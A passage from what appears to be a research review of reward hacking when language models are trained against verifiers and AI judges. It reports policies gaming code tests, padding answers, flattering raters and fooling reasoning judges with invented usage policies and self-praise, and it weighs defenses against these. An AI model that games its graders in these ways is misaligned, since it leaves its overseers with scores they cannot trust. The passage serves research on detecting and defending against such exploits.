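| Code problems solved | 31.6% | 37.1% | 34.8% | 36.5% | 36.8% | 38.4% |

The auditor reduced all three problems more than the other defenses did, and the policy solved more tasks. The study is also one of the few to directly compare an ensemble and a KL penalty against exploits that neither was built for. Both reduced the exploitation, but much of it remained.

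The auditor's advantage over the retrained reward model more likely comes from using information that the score discards than from continuous checking, the explanation Beigi and colleagues give. The retrained model also scores every response, and both are fixed while the policy trains, so a policy could in principle learn to exploit either one. GPT-4 decided which programs counted as gaming the tests, so the measure of gaming depends on another model's judgment.

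Protection transferred only partly to exploits the auditor hadn't seen. An auditor trained on sycophancy worked well against excessive length, and vice versa, but both were little better than chance at detecting gamed code. The method may also miss misspecification that comes from the raters. If the raters preferred padded answers, padding is part of the preferred direction, so *C* is high and the auditor may treat padded answers as genuine. Beigi and colleagues acknowledge that flaws in the preference data may need other remedies.

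Researchers can also audit the policy's activations. Gupta and Joshi report that training against an activation direction associated with shortcuts cut Phi-4-mini's hack rate from 99.9% to 24.9% and raised the share of problems it solved from 1.2% to 12.0%. Suppressing that direction only while the model wrote its answers left the hack rate at 72.3%.

### Judges that reason before scoring

Liu and colleagues tested whether judges that reason before scoring, which should catch more mistakes, are also harder to exploit. They trained judges of 1.7 to 14 billion parameters to imitate the scores of the larger gold judge, gpt-oss-120b. Every policy trained with a judge that gave only a score ended up hacking that judge. The gold judge's scores for these policies rose and then fell, and a larger training judge only delayed the fall.

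Policies trained with reasoning judges could also fool the gold judge, using the invented usage policies and self-praise described earlier. Liu and colleagues added rules against this strategy to the gold judge's instructions, but the judge still failed to detect the exploit.

Agreement with the gold judge on ordinary responses didn't predict any of this. A 14-billion-parameter judge that gave only scores had an agreement of 0.88, where 1 is perfect, and a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge had 0.86. Another 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge had 0.85, but it was trained only on the gold judge's scores, not its reasoning. Policies trained with this last judge fooled it but not the gold judge. One possible explanation is that a judge that imitates the gold judge's reasoning also learns its blind spots.

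This is a clear case of masking, because the better training judge closed the gap between its scores and the gold judge's while the policy was still cheating. The exploit also appeared late. Gold scores increased slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps and then rose sharply, so a 300-step experiment like Lyu and colleagues' could have missed the exploit.

### Which errors researchers have tested fixes against

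Defenses against manipulation have also been tested narrowly, like the other work in Gupta and Joshi's 58 studies. The table lists some of Gupta and Joshi's main categories of fix.

| Fix | Errors in the tests | Main gap in the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Correcting rewards for known error rates | Random errors, rejected formats, real reward models | No test with an exploitable false positive |
| Stronger verifiers | Rejected correct answers, judge hacking | Studies rarely report the new verifier's own false positives |
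| Judge hardening | Known and newly found false positives | One policy and judge in training |
| Auditing data and tests | Wrong labels, weak tests, inherited hacking | Covers only what developers audit |
| Protecting the environment | Loopholes in graders and test programs | Few tests during training |
| Alternating with an exact verifier | Planted errors that cause plateaus or collapse | The policy keeps the exploit |
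| Combining judges | Correlated errors, known tricks | No tests during training |

Only seven studies tested a defense against exploitable false positives during reinforcement learning, and each used one task or a few models. No study showed that a single fix could handle random, systematic and exploitable errors together.

That conclusion has limits. The survey covers verifiers and judges, and includes reward models trained on human preferences only where they help explain verifier errors, so it provides less evidence about ensembles and uncertainty penalties for such models. Its search was limited to English-language work up to September 2026. It also misses at least one relevant result. Rentschler and Roberts trained a policy against four combined evaluators, and its accuracy still collapsed. The evidence is also narrow, since 44 of the 46 studies that trained a policy used a Qwen model,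 and most used math problems. Several important results come from a single run or a single pairing of policy and judge.

A test of all three kinds of error would need a task with an exact answer, so that researchers could measure the true reward without another judge. They could start with a clean verifier and add every combination of random errors, a systematic error that the policy can't exploit, and an exploitable false positive. That makes eight conditions, including the one without errors, and each needs runs with and without the fix. The exploitable flaw should be a natural one that nobody used to build the fix, or the test will favor methods designed around it.

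Each condition also needs many runs, because whether a policy finds a flaw depends on chance. If half of all runs collapse without a fix, three runs will all avoid collapse by luck 12.5% of the time, but ten will do so only 0.1% of the time. Ten runs per condition would make 160 runs for each fix. Lyu and colleagues' main runs took an average of 4.8 hours on one GPU, so 160 runs would take about 770 GPU hours, which many academic groups could manage for a small model. Repeating the test with a second model family would double the GPU hours.

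Throughout training, the researchers would need to measure the verifier's error rates on the policy's current responses. Afterward, they should search the fixed evaluator for new flaws and train the policy briefly with the original evaluator again. If hacking returns much faster than it first appeared, the fix has probably suppressed the exploit without removing what the policy learned about it.
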